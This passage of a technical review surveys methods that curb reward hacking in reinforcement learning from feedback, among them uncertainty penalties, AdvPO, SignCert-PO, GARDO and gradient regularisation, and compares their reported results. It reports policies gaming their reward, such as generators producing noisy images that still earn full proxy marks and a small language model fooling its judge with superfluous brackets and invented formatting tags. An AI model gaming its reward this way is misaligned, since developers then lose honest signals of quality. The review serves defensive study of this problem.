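At β = 1, the opponent raises the combined probability of the two low-scoring models from 20% to 93%. The shortcut is too lenient here because the variance doesn't depend on whether the outliers are low or high. If eight models had scored the response 0.4 and two had scored it 4.4, the mean and variance would be the same, so the shortcut would still give −0.08, while the exact formula would give 0.62. At β = 0.25, the shortcut is too harsh and gives a reward lower than any of the ten scores.

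Hahami and colleagues nonetheless recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, which have too few scores to estimate the shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance has a typical error of about 71%. They also suggest setting λ from the KL coefficient used in training, which would leave one less setting to tune. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, λ would be 50, and the reward in the example would drop to about −127. Coste and colleagues set λ to only 0.1 in reinforcement learning. Hahami and colleagues allow the two coefficients to be set separately, and these numbers suggest that developers would need to do so. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it does not test setting λ from the KL coefficient.

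The same mathematics has an optimistic version. A Bayesian treatment averages exp(r/β) over the possible rewards and uses β · log( average of exp(r/β) ) as the reward, which raises the reward in the example to 1.78 at β = 1. Uncertainty alone therefore does not justify a deduction. The case for a deduction depends on assuming an opponent, and training resembles one because it favours responses that the reward model overrates.

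### One opponent for all responses

Subtracting each response's own uncertainty from its reward uses the worst case for every response separately. Zhang and colleagues object that all the scores depend on the same final-layer weights, which cannot be wrong in a different way for each response. Their method, AdvPO, finds the set of weights, within a confidence region around the estimate, that gives the policy's responses the lowest average reward. It then trains the policy on the rewards those weights produce.

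Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, with embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and an uncertainty of 1 each. Penalizing each response separately lowers both scores by 1. An adversary that must choose one set of weights for both responses cannot lower the average score, because any change that lowers the first score raises the second by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less conservative than separate penalties.

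AdvPO also scores a set of acceptable reference responses with the same altered weights and trains the policy to score higher than they do. GPT-4 and people compared its responses with those from other methods. Against plain training, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons and lost 18% on summaries of Reddit posts, and won 31% and lost 20% on Anthropic's chat data. Against separate penalties based on the same uncertainty estimates, it won 67% and lost 30% on summaries, and won 36% and lost 24.5% on chat.

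The reference responses probably explain much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries, where it beat a version of itself without them by 74% to 17%. That margin is wider than its lead over separate penalties, so the results do not show that a shared opponent is better than separate ones.

### How easily an update reverses

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that reward hacking often comes from updates in the wrong direction, which occur when a response's advantage (its score minus the group's average) has the wrong sign. Its method, SignCert-PO, calculates for each response how far the reward model would have to change before the advantage switched sign.

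To keep this cheap, it considers changes only to the final-layer weights, which turn a response's features h into a score. If A is the advantage and h̄ is the group's average features, the smallest change that brings the advantage to zero has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The direction of an update is therefore fragile when the score is close to the group's average or the features are unusual for the group. A separate opponent may then change the weights by up to ε against each response, which multiplies its advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Here are three responses from a larger group, with ε = 0.4:

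| Response | Advantage | Feature distance | Δ | Weight | Advantage used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| B | −2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| C | +3 | 10 | 0.3 | −0.33 | −1 |

Response C has the highest score of the three, but training now makes it less likely. SignCert-PO sets ε in each batch so that a chosen share of responses, between 10% and 50% in the tests, has a Δ below ε. It therefore reverses that share of updates no matter how accurate the reward model is. The formula can also give responses near the group's average large advantages with the wrong sign. With a feature distance of 4, a response scoring 0.1 above average gets an advantage of −1.5, while one scoring 0.1 below gets +1.5.

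The paper objects to a shared opponent because it produces uniform pessimism. The worst single change in the weights defines one direction in feature space, and each response's penalty depends on how far its features point that way, regardless of whether the response's own advantage could easily switch sign. A response with a secure ranking can therefore lose as much as one with a fragile ranking. The paper acknowledges that separate opponents are more conservative overall, which Zhang and colleagues set out to avoid. The two papers differ over whether it matters more to limit the total caution or to direct it at the right responses.

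### Tests against a gold model

The paper compared SignCert-PO with several other methods on summaries and on following instructions. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model for Pythia 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger policies. The table gives the percentage of outputs that the gold model preferred to a reference answer:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
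|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Plain training | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Penalised ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings. In the sixth, summarization with Qwen 1.5B, it scored slightly less than plain training and 12 points less than BSPO, a method that keeps the policy close to outputs its earlier version could plausibly have produced.

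Much of SignCert-PO's largest lead over plain training comes from avoiding a late collapse. On summaries with Pythia 1B, plain training reached 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. Stopping each method at its peak would cut the lead from 39 points to about 6, although a developer would need an outside measure of quality to find that peak. SignCert-PO also still needed a KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, gold reward collapsed under both methods.

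The lead was also small for larger policies. A single run with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy scored 89.0%, compared with 87.3% for plain training. The researchers chose every method's settings by its win rate on the evaluation prompts, so the results show how well each method can do when the developer can consult the true reward during tuning. A different judge, Gemma 3 27B, ranked the Pythia 1B policies in the same order, with 43.7% for SignCert-PO and 25.1% for AdvPO.

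The ensemble's result conflicts with the findings of Coste and colleagues. On Pythia 1B, the ensemble left the policy worse than before reinforcement learning, and larger reward models did not help. This ensemble had three members, while Coste and colleagues used five, and it subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable gap in performance between three and four members. The task and the training algorithm also differed, so the cause of the conflict is unclear.

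### Choosing the size of the discount

Sun and colleagues tested their reward model, PURM, by subtracting λ times its uncertainty from each reward. They trained the proxy reward model on half of their preference data and treated the scores of a second reward model, trained on the other half, as the true reward. With a standard reward model as the proxy, the true reward of a 3-billion-parameter policy began to fall after about 1,500 steps. With PURM and λ = 10, the true reward peaked higher and did not begin to fall until about 3,000 steps. An ensemble of five reward models delayed the fall slightly.

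The result depended heavily on λ. With λ = 0, PURM did only slightly better than the standard model, so the penalty accounts for most of the gain. With λ = 100, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Uncertainty in the λ = 10 run was roughly between 0.04 and 0.14, so the penalty was about 0.4 to 1.4 points. With λ = 100, the same uncertainty values would subtract 4 to 14 points, as much as or more than most of the rewards in the λ = 10 run.

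UARM, the quantile model of Pan and colleagues, discounts the advantage instead of the reward. Each response's advantage gets the weight

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

The noise variance comes from the width of the response's predicted interval. The signal variance is the variance of the group's scores minus their average noise variance. A response with a wide interval therefore has little influence on the update.

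In an example from Pan and colleagues, four responses to a request for a brief tip have an average score of 9. A concise answer scores 8, and a long, repetitive one scores 20. Standard training would discourage the concise answer and strongly encourage the long one. UARM reduces the long answer's weight to almost zero, but it still computes the average from the original scores, so training still discourages the concise answer for being below average. Subtracting 15 points from the long answer's score would lower the average to 5.25, which is below the concise answer's score. Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking in their abstract, but their experiments test only the prediction of ratings, and they leave policy training to future work.

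### A KL penalty that grows with uncertainty

A graded rule can also vary the KL penalty instead of the reward. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply each response's KL term by the variance of its reward, which increases the penalty for moving towards responses with uncertain rewards. For each of seven pairings of policy and reward model, they trained 80 policies with this rule and 80 with an ordinary penalty.

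Average true reward did not differ significantly in any pairing, but results varied less between runs. For GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models, the share of runs that ended below the reference policy fell from 29% to 5%. In the other six pairings, it fell from 18–48% to 6–41%. The advantage shrank when the researchers narrowed the scoring range, which made the uncertainties more alike.

The comparison probably did not give both methods the same budget. In Banerjee and colleagues' algorithm, the ordinary KL term has a weight of 1, while the other rule uses the reward's variance as the weight. In the pairing where they varied the scoring range, the widest range produced standard deviations whose variance across the dataset was 17. The average reward variance, and therefore the average penalty weight, must have been at least 17. A uniform penalty that strong might also have made the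 runs more alike. The test also left out consistent errors in the six pairings that used prompted language models as judges, because the noise there was random around the true reward.

### What a graded discount costs compared with a gate

A graded discount changes every reward, including those that need no correction. Suppose two well-understood responses have correct average scores of 2.0 and 2.1, with variances of 0.1 and 0.4. Subtracting λ = 0.5 times the variance lowers their rewards to 1.95 and 1.90, so the worse response gets the higher reward. A gate that acts only on variances above 1 would preserve their order.

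The total deduction is also not fixed in advance, because λ sets only the deduction per unit of uncertainty, and uncertainty changes during training. Coste and colleagues found that the variance within the ensemble started much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones, so the same λ subtracted more from the first step. The variance then grew by about 20% under the variance-penalised rule, compared with about 150% under the mean rule. To keep the total deduction within a set limit, a developer would have to measure the average deduction and keep adjusting λ, like the Lagrange multiplier in the allocation problem. A gate that flags the most uncertain tenth of each batch keeps the flagged share constant without such adjustments, but it flags a tenth even when every score in the batch is sound.

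## Applying the KL penalty only to the most suspect samples

GARDO, built by He and colleagues, is a gate of this kind and the clearest test so far of concentrating a KL penalty on the most suspect samples. The policy is an image generator that turns random noise into a picture over several steps. In the main experiments, the policy is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a public model. The underlying training algorithm, Flow-GRPO, compares 24 images for each prompt.

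Two automatic checks serve as proxy rewards. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether a picture has the objects, counts, colours and positions specified in the prompt. In the OCR task, the picture must contain a given text, and the score falls with each wrong character. Neither check covers anything else, so a noisy picture with a blurred background can get full marks. Training without a penalty produced many such pictures.

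### The argument for penalising a tenth

He et al. argue that only samples with a spurious reward need the KL penalty, because a reward error does harm where the proxy ranks two outputs in the wrong order. They say that uncertainty identifies these samples, and they conclude from their training runs that penalising about 10% of the images is enough.

One gap in the argument is that a ranking error involves two outputs, but the penalty applies to only one. Suppose three good images score 0.6 and an overrated one scores 1.0. The average is 0.7, so training discourages the good images. A penalty on the overrated image slows the policy's move towards it but leaves the good images below average.

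Scorers can disagree about an image because they measure different aspects of quality, though He et al. interpret disagreement as a sign that the image lies outside the reward models' training data. For example, an OCR tool used as the proxy reward can perfectly read the text in a picture that the other scorers rate poorly because it is ugly. This disagreement is not epistemic uncertainty, since more training data for the OCR tool would not remove it.

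All the reported GARDO runs start with a 10% share, so they don't show how well 5% or 30% would work. He and colleagues show examples of flagged images with high proxy scores and very low scores on other measures, but they report neither recall nor lift, so we don't know how many hacked images the flag missed.

### The flag and its controller

The flag compares an image's rank under the proxy with its rank under two auxiliary reward models, which play no direct part in the reward. One, called Aesthetic, predicts how attractive a picture looks. The other, ImageReward, learned from human preferences between images. For each scorer, let w be the number of other images in the batch that an image beats, divided by the batch size. The uncertainty is

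U = w(proxy) − average of w(Aesthetic) and w(ImageReward)

In a batch of 24 images, an image that beats 20 others on the proxy, 4 on Aesthetic and 8 on ImageReward has a U of 0.83 − 0.25, or 0.58. An image that beats 20 others under all three scorers has a U of zero, whether it deserves its rank or all three overrate it. Ranks remove differences in scale between the scorers and give U a direction. An image that the proxy underrates gets a negative U, so the flag picks out only scores that look too high.

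For each prompt, the gate applies a KL penalty with β = 0.04 to the 10% of images with the highest U and no penalty to the rest. In a group of 24, that is two or three images.

A controller adjusts the flagged share by comparing the average U of the current batch with the averages from the last 20 rounds of training. If the new average is higher than all of them, the controller increases the share by a tenth of its value, for example from 10% to 11%. If it is lower than all of them, the controller reduces the share by a tenth. This is meant to apply more caution as uncertainty rises.

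The formula in the paper cannot do this. When no two images tie, every scorer's win rates have the same average, so the average U is zero in every batch. The flagged share therefore changes only when there are ties. Every image with perfectly rendered text scores 1, and a tie counts as a win for neither image. If 12 of 24 images have perfect text and there are no other ties, the average U falls to −0.11. The flagged share can therefore shrink because the generator has become better at the proxy task, even if errors are growing. He and colleagues report that the share stayed around 10% throughout training, which is consistent with a controller that rarely adjusts it.

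### Resetting the reference policy

GARDO also resets the reference policy to a copy of the current policy whenever the KL term exceeds 0.0001, and at least every 100 training steps. A run of 2,000 steps therefore has about 20 resets or more. Immediately after a reset, the two policies are identical, so even suspect images carry no penalty. The penalty slows changes to the policy on suspect images without keeping the policy close to the original model.

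Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a way to see how much this loosens the restraint. If training reaches the best policy before each reset, the reward enters the formula for the best policy once per round, and after n rounds the result is

π_n(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(n · r(x, y) / β)

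This is the best policy for a fixed reference with a coefficient of β/n. With β = 0.04, twenty rounds would be equivalent to a coefficient of 0.002. GARDO's rounds are too short to reach the best policy and most of its images carry no penalty, so this figure suggests only that the effective coefficient is below 0.04.

In practice, however, resets did more than weaken the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested resets without a gate, training language models to summarise Reddit posts and using a separate gold model as the truth. For Pythia 1B, resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed coefficient they tried matched this. The gains were 8 points for Pythia 2.8B and 16 for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, but Qwen 2.5 1.5B did not improve.

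Another part of GARDO is meant to keep the images varied. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from the most similar image in its group, as measured by a separate vision model. Distances between images for one prompt average about 0.2, and the distance to the nearest image is usually smaller, so the rule as written usually cuts positive advantages to a fifth or less and leaves negative ones unchanged. He and colleagues nevertheless describe it as amplifying the reward of good images that are also unusual. Some of its benefit may come from weaker, and so more cautious, updates towards high-scoring images.

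### Results

The table shows results on GenEval after 2,000 training steps. HPSv3 and PickScore are models of human preference, and no method used them in training. Diversity measures how much images for the same prompt differ.

| Method | GenEval (proxy) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.9 |
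| Uniform penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| Gate and reset, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 20.0 |
| Full method, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

The two baselines leave out a common step that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When the scores are nearly equal, that division turns trivial differences into large updates. When no KL penalty was applied, omitting the division raised HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91.

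Training without a penalty lowered HPSv3 by 2.79 points from the base model. The gate and reset together avoided about 60% of that loss without lowering the proxy score, and the full method avoided about 85%. The uniform penalty kept HPSv3 above the base model's level, but its proxy score was 14 points lower.

GARDO did better on the OCR task. After 600 steps, the full method had a proxy score of 0.92 and an HPSv3 of 9.75, slightly above the base model's 9.70. Training without a penalty reached the same proxy score but an HPSv3 of only 8.32, while the uniform penalty gave a lower proxy score of 0.86 and a higher HPSv3 of 9.89. By 1,400 steps, the full method's proxy score had risen to 0.96 and its HPSv3 had fallen to 9.51, so HPSv3 was still declining slowly.

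He and colleagues also applied GARDO to DiffusionNFT, an algorithm that learns by contrasting high-scoring images with low-scoring ones. These are the results on GenEval:

| Method | Steps | GenEval (proxy) | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 |
| Uniform penalty, β = 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 |
| Uniform penalty, β = 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 |
| Full method, β = 0.04 | 400 | 0.95 | 12.17 |

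Here the full method scored highest on both measures. Its diversity, 14.6, was also higher than that of the other three runs, but still far below the base model's 21.8.

A counting test measured how the penalty affects new behaviour. The generator trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then had to draw ten, which the base model did correctly 1% of the time. Accuracy was 9% with a uniform penalty of 0.04, 27% with 0.01, 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO. The stronger uniform penalty suppressed the new skill, which is consistent with the case against uniform caution. The weaker penalty barely affected the new skill but lowered accuracy on the trained numbers from 77% to 56%.

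### Unequal budgets and unseparated parts

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of concentrating the penalty, because GARDO's faster learning could come from a smaller total penalty. A coefficient of 0.04 on 10% of images averages 0.004 per image, while the uniform baseline in the main GenEval and OCR runs applied 0.01 to every image, 2.5 times as much. In the DiffusionNFT runs, the uniform penalty was ten times as large on average.

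Linear interpolation between the GenEval results for no penalty and for β = 0.01 gives a proxy score of 0.89 and an HPSv3 of 8.2 for a uniform penalty of 0.004. The gate and reset did somewhat better, with 0.95 and 8.6, but the true relationship may not be linear. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a uniform penalty of only 0.001 reduced early reward hacking in another image generator trained on several rewards at once. It also improved the final result on GenEval2 without lowering the final value of any reward. If weak uniform penalties often work this well, a coefficient of 0.004 could have matched the gate.

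In the GARDO paper, He and colleagues report results without the diversity component, but none for either the gate or the resets without the other. Since resets alone produced large gains in some of Ackermann and colleagues' runs, they may account for much of GARDO's advantage. A direct test of the flag would penalise a random 10% of images instead of the flagged ones and keep everything else the same.

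The choice of test metrics also favours GARDO. It uses Aesthetic and ImageReward scores to select which images to penalise, and both are also among the measures of held-out quality. When trained on GenEval, the full method scored above the base model on these two metrics but below it on HPSv3 and PickScore, the two preference models not used in the selection. A fifth measure, of how well the picture matches the prompt, also improved, but GenEval training rewards much the same thing.

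The paper defines a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it can do worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. If HPSv3 stands in for the true reward, GARDO's policy on GenEval ended up worse than the model it started from. The gate reduced reward hacking on GenEval but did not prevent it.

GARDO's auxiliary models give its flag outside information that a plain KL penalty lacks. Such a penalty uses only the policy and the automatic checker, so the proof by Moya and colleagues that the training record alone is not enough also covers it. The outside information helps only where the auxiliary models are more accurate than the proxy.

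The auxiliary models could also serve as rewards. He and colleagues tried this without a penalty, giving OCR a weight of 0.8 and each auxiliary model a weight of 0.1. The OCR score rose much more slowly than with GARDO. They do not report held-out quality for that run, so it does not show which use of the auxiliary models protects better against hacking.

### Equal steps or equal scores

Most of the GARDO comparisons stop every method after the same number of steps, so a penalty can appear to prevent reward hacking merely because it slows training. According to *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), a KL penalty mostly does just slow training, since runs with and without one showed similar hacking once they reached comparable rewards. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) avoids this problem by training every method until its proxy score nears the same value before comparing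 the other measures.

Two of GARDO's results come close to such a comparison. On GenEval, the run with no penalty ended with a proxy score of 0.94 and an HPSv3 score of 6.91, while the run with the gate and reset ended with 0.95 and 8.61. Because the proxy scores are nearly equal, slower progress on the proxy cannot explain the difference in HPSv3. With DiffusionNFT, the run with a uniform penalty reached a proxy score of 0.90 after 1,200 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 10.04, while the full method reached 0.95 after 400 steps, with 12.17. The DiffusionNFT result is the best evidence that GARDO improves on a uniform penalty, though it involves the full method and a much heavier uniform penalty.

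In the main GenEval runs, the policy trained with the uniform penalty stopped at a proxy score of 0.81. Its higher HPSv3 score may reflect less training on the proxy, since under DiffusionNFT the uniform run lost 1.47 HPSv3 points as its proxy score rose from 0.72 to 0.90. The main runs therefore cannot show whether the gate or the uniform penalty gives better images at the same proxy score.

### Evidence from 2026 on where the penalty helps

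GARDO does not appear to have been independently replicated as of December 2026. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO, includes GARDO but describes its reference policy as a moving average of past policies, whereas the GARDO paper specifies outright resets.

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) provides some support for the premise that some samples need the KL penalty and others don't. The study compared two versions of an image generator, one trained with a uniform KL penalty and one without, using 32 images from each version for each of 553 prompts. Their average success rates differed by only 0.006, but on 117 prompts the rates differed by more than 0.1. The version trained without the penalty did better on 62 of those prompts and worse on 55.

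Many of those 117 differences could be chance. If both versions had a 50% success rate on a prompt, their results on samples of 32 images would differ by more than 0.1 over a third of the time. But the largest differences are too big to be chance. On four prompts, the version with the penalty succeeded at most 3 times in 32, while the version without it succeeded at least 25 times. The version with the penalty did better on "a cow and a horse", drawing it correctly 30 times, compared with 9 for the base model. The version without the penalty drew it correctly 3 times, because its images had collapsed onto a single composition.

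A uniform penalty can thus block an improvement on one prompt and protect an improvement on another in the same run. A perfect gate would remove the penalty from the first prompt and keep it on the second. But GARDO's gate picks images within each prompt's group and penalises the same share for every prompt, so it could not exempt a prompt on which the penalty only does harm.

### A uniform rival that targets sharp peaks

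Some newer methods reduce reward hacking by applying one rule to all samples, without flagging suspect ones. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) corrects clipping, which limits how much a single update may change an image's probability. Liu and colleagues explain that the ratio of new to old probabilities drifts below 1 during training while the clipping range stays centred on 1, so clipping fails to restrain some updates. Re-centring the ratios reduced over-optimisation on several image generators, including the one that GARDO uses, without a heavy KL penalty.

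Ackermann and colleagues propose a different uniform method, gradient regularisation. They argue that hacked rewards often sit on sharp peaks. A language model acting as judge may give a wrong answer high marks because of some odd formatting, and a slightly different answer with the same content would lose them. True quality should change little between two such similar answers. Their method therefore steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the policy's weights change slightly. It maximises

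average reward − γ · ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient of the average reward with respect to the policy's weights and γ sets the strength. The system estimates the effect of the extra term by computing the gradient, moving the weights a tiny distance along it and computing the gradient again. In one set-up this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

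The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. The instruction results are the percentage of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference response. The mathematics results are true accuracy after training against a small language model as judge.

| Method | Instructions, 0.5B | Instructions, 1.5B | Instructions, 3B | Maths, 0.5B | Maths, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
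| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 | – | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Gradient regularisation did best in every column. Without regularisation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics collapsed. The 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. When an exact rule, rather than a judge, checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, while gradient regularisation raised it to 56.2%. A penalty applied to every sample therefore need not do much harm where the reward is reliable, if what it penalises is rare there.

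The comparison has limits. The researchers did not tune the strength of either penalty in the mathematics runs. They also repeated the instruction experiment at 1.5 billion parameters with two other reward models. With the most accurate of the three reward models, resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation (42.4% against 40.2%).

Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method might favour a reward that is flat but wrong, though they did not observe this. A learned preference for longer answers could be an example, since the reward would rise gently with each added sentence without forming a sharp peak. GARDO's flag could catch such an error if its auxiliary models did not share it.

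No direct test has compared the two methods. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the idea of flattening the reward to image generators, using small changes to both inputs and parameters. Its objection to methods like GARDO is that they often require extra modules or training losses. He and colleagues, who developed GARDO, also name its dependence on auxiliary models as its main limitation, and they leave open whether it can scale to video.

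### Penalties on single tokens

In language models, the KL penalty can also vary between tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, relax the penalty on tokens where the reference model is unsure. They multiply each token's part of the penalty by Jᵏ, where k is a constant and

J = (H_max − H) / H_max

H is the entropy of the reference model's prediction, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible tokens, and H_max is the largest possible value of H. J is 1 when the model is certain and 0 when every token is equally likely. With k = 10, a token with J = 0.99 keeps 90% of its penalty and one with J = 0.6 keeps less than 1%.

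The researchers tested this on addition with a GPT-2 model of 85 million parameters. The model first learned to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and was then trained with reinforcement learning on eight-digit numbers. The outcome depended on a few tokens where the model had to process the extra digit and tended to treat the number as shorter. An error on one of these tokens always led to a wrong answer, and the model was less certain about them than about other tokens.

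The model learned to get these tokens right and kept doing so under the weighted penalty. Under the ordinary penalty, it often fell back to its initial probabilities and was clearly less accurate. The weighted penalty did better over a wide range of k. However, the experiment covered only one narrow task with a very small model, and Vassoyan and colleagues note that the weighting does not help where the reference model is confidently wrong.

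This rule relaxes the penalty under uncertainty, while GARDO adds caution, because they measure different kinds of uncertainty. Vassoyan and colleagues measure how unsure the reference model is about what to write next, whereas GARDO flags finished outputs whose scores may be unreliable. In the addition task, the reward checks the sum exactly, so exploring freely at uncertain tokens carries no risk of reward hacking. The experiment shows the drawback of a uniform penalty, but it does not test a defence against faulty rewards.

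Later token-level methods differ in which tokens they constrain most. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies the KL constraint to tokens where the model is confident, as Vassoyan and colleagues do. It does this to stop the model from settling on a narrow set of answers too early. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) instead applies the strictest penalty to the tokens that matter most to the reward, on the grounds that over-optimisation is most likely there.

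This second rule would restrain the decisive tokens in the addition task. When the reward is exact, this would hold back learning where the model most needs to change, but errors in a learned reward could do the most damage at those same tokens. Neither token importance nor the reference model's uncertainty measures how reliable the reward is, so a developer can't use them to determine which case applies.

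## Sending flagged cases to a stronger judge or a person, or refusing them

A penalty can slow a policy's move towards an overrated output, but it does not correct the score. A stronger judge or a person can replace that score with a better one. A deployed system can also refuse to answer, which prevents a bad output without supplying a good one.

### When to hand over a case

Suppose a system's best answer has a probability p of being right, a wrong answer does harm L, and handing the case over costs c. The expected loss from answering is (1 − p) · L, so the system should hand the case over when

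(1 − p) · L > c

This is Chow's rule, the basis of selective prediction, in which a model answers some inputs and passes on the rest. Lonkar's review rule is the same condition, except that it also allows for errors that remain after review. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) dates Chow's rule to 1957. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out how errors and refusals trade off under the rule.

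When all mistakes are equally bad, the rule ranks cases by the chance that the best answer is wrong. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) points out that ranking them by entropy can give a different order. Suppose one input has two possible answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another has three, with probabilities of 62%, 19% and 19%. The second has the higher entropy, but the first should go to a reviewer sooner because its best answer is more likely to be wrong (40% against 38%).

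Chow also showed that one can calculate the error rate from the refusal rates at different thresholds, without labels. Suppose a system refuses whenever the chance of error exceeds 20%. If lowering that threshold to 19% makes it refuse another 1% of inputs, each of those inputs had a chance of error between 19% and 20%, so the error rate falls by about 0.2 percentage points. Adding up such steps from a threshold of zero gives the error rate at any threshold.

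*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, a content filter might give 90% confidence for both "harmful" and "harmless" verdicts, but be right about 95% of the "harmful" ones and only 75% of the "harmless" ones. If a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 15%, a single threshold of 85% confidence would accept both kinds of verdict, even though 25% of the "harmless" ones are wrong. A stricter threshold for "harmless" verdicts would send them to a reviewer.

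Such probabilities can be very inaccurate. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), two language models estimated from the facts of 200 cases whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21 for GPT-5.5. Saka then used standard formulas for weighing evidence to combine each model's estimates for single paragraphs, and the gap rose to 46 points for both models. The formulas assumed that 90% of cases involved violations, as in the training data, but only half of the 200 cases did.

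### From a fixed capacity to a percentile

Developers often know how many cases they can review better than they know what a review is worth. If reviewers can take 1,000 of 10,000 cases, and all reviews take equally long and work equally well, the cut-off is the 90th percentile of expected loss. The expected loss at the cut-off is the value of one more review. If it is 3, extra capacity is worth having when a review costs less than 3.

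With a fixed uncertainty cut-off, the share of cases sent to the judge can vary widely. Xu and colleagues used a cut-off of 1.35, which flagged about a quarter of each benchmark but only 6.6% of the pairs that a policy produced in training. Their judge could handle 200 requests a minute, and they suggest adjusting the cut-off during training to stay within such a limit. Setting the cut-off at a percentile of recent uncertainty scores adjusts it automatically.

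### Risk–coverage curves

Two numbers describe a selective predictor at a given threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives a risk–coverage curve. Suppose a model sorts its inputs by confidence into five equal groups, with error rates of 1%, 3%, 6%, 15% and 45%:

| Coverage | Groups answered | Selective risk |
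|---|---|---|
| 100% | all five | 14% |
| 80% | four most confident | 6.3% |
| 60% | three most confident | 3.3% |
| 40% | two most confident | 2% |
| 20% | most confident only | 1% |

Handing over the fifth of cases where the model is least confident more than halves the error rate on the remaining cases (the selective risk), and each further fifth reduces it by less. If the model refused cases at random, this rate would stay at 14% however many it refused.

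Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific questions, also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage, which are more realistic settings for a deployed system. The area depends on the model's overall accuracy as well as on how well it chooses which questions to refuse. In the example, the area is about 4%. A model that errs 3% of the time and refuses at random has an area of 3%, so it looks better even though its refusals are useless.

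Risk and coverage need reporting together, as another of Saka's results illustrates. Saka built a system that decides some human-rights cases automatically and leaves the rest for a lawyer, and tested it on 1,000 cases before and after tuning:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cases decided automatically | 85.9% | 96.8% |
| Wrong automatic decisions, as a share of all cases | 3.8% | 0.5% |
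| Share of would-be errors left for a lawyer | 72.1% | 96.3% |

Coverage, the share of cases the system decided automatically, can be calculated from the first two rows. After tuning, 3.2% of automatic decisions were wrong, and these errors made up 0.5% of all cases, so the system decided about 16% of cases and lawyers would still have to read about five in six. Before tuning, it decided about 27% of cases and got 14.1% of those wrong. Its error rate over all cases was about 13.6%, so it selected cases no better than chance. Always predicting a violation would have been right in 89.8% of cases. The language models had scored only 200 cases, so these results probably come from the simpler word-frequency model that Saka also tested.

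### A stronger judge for uncertain pairs

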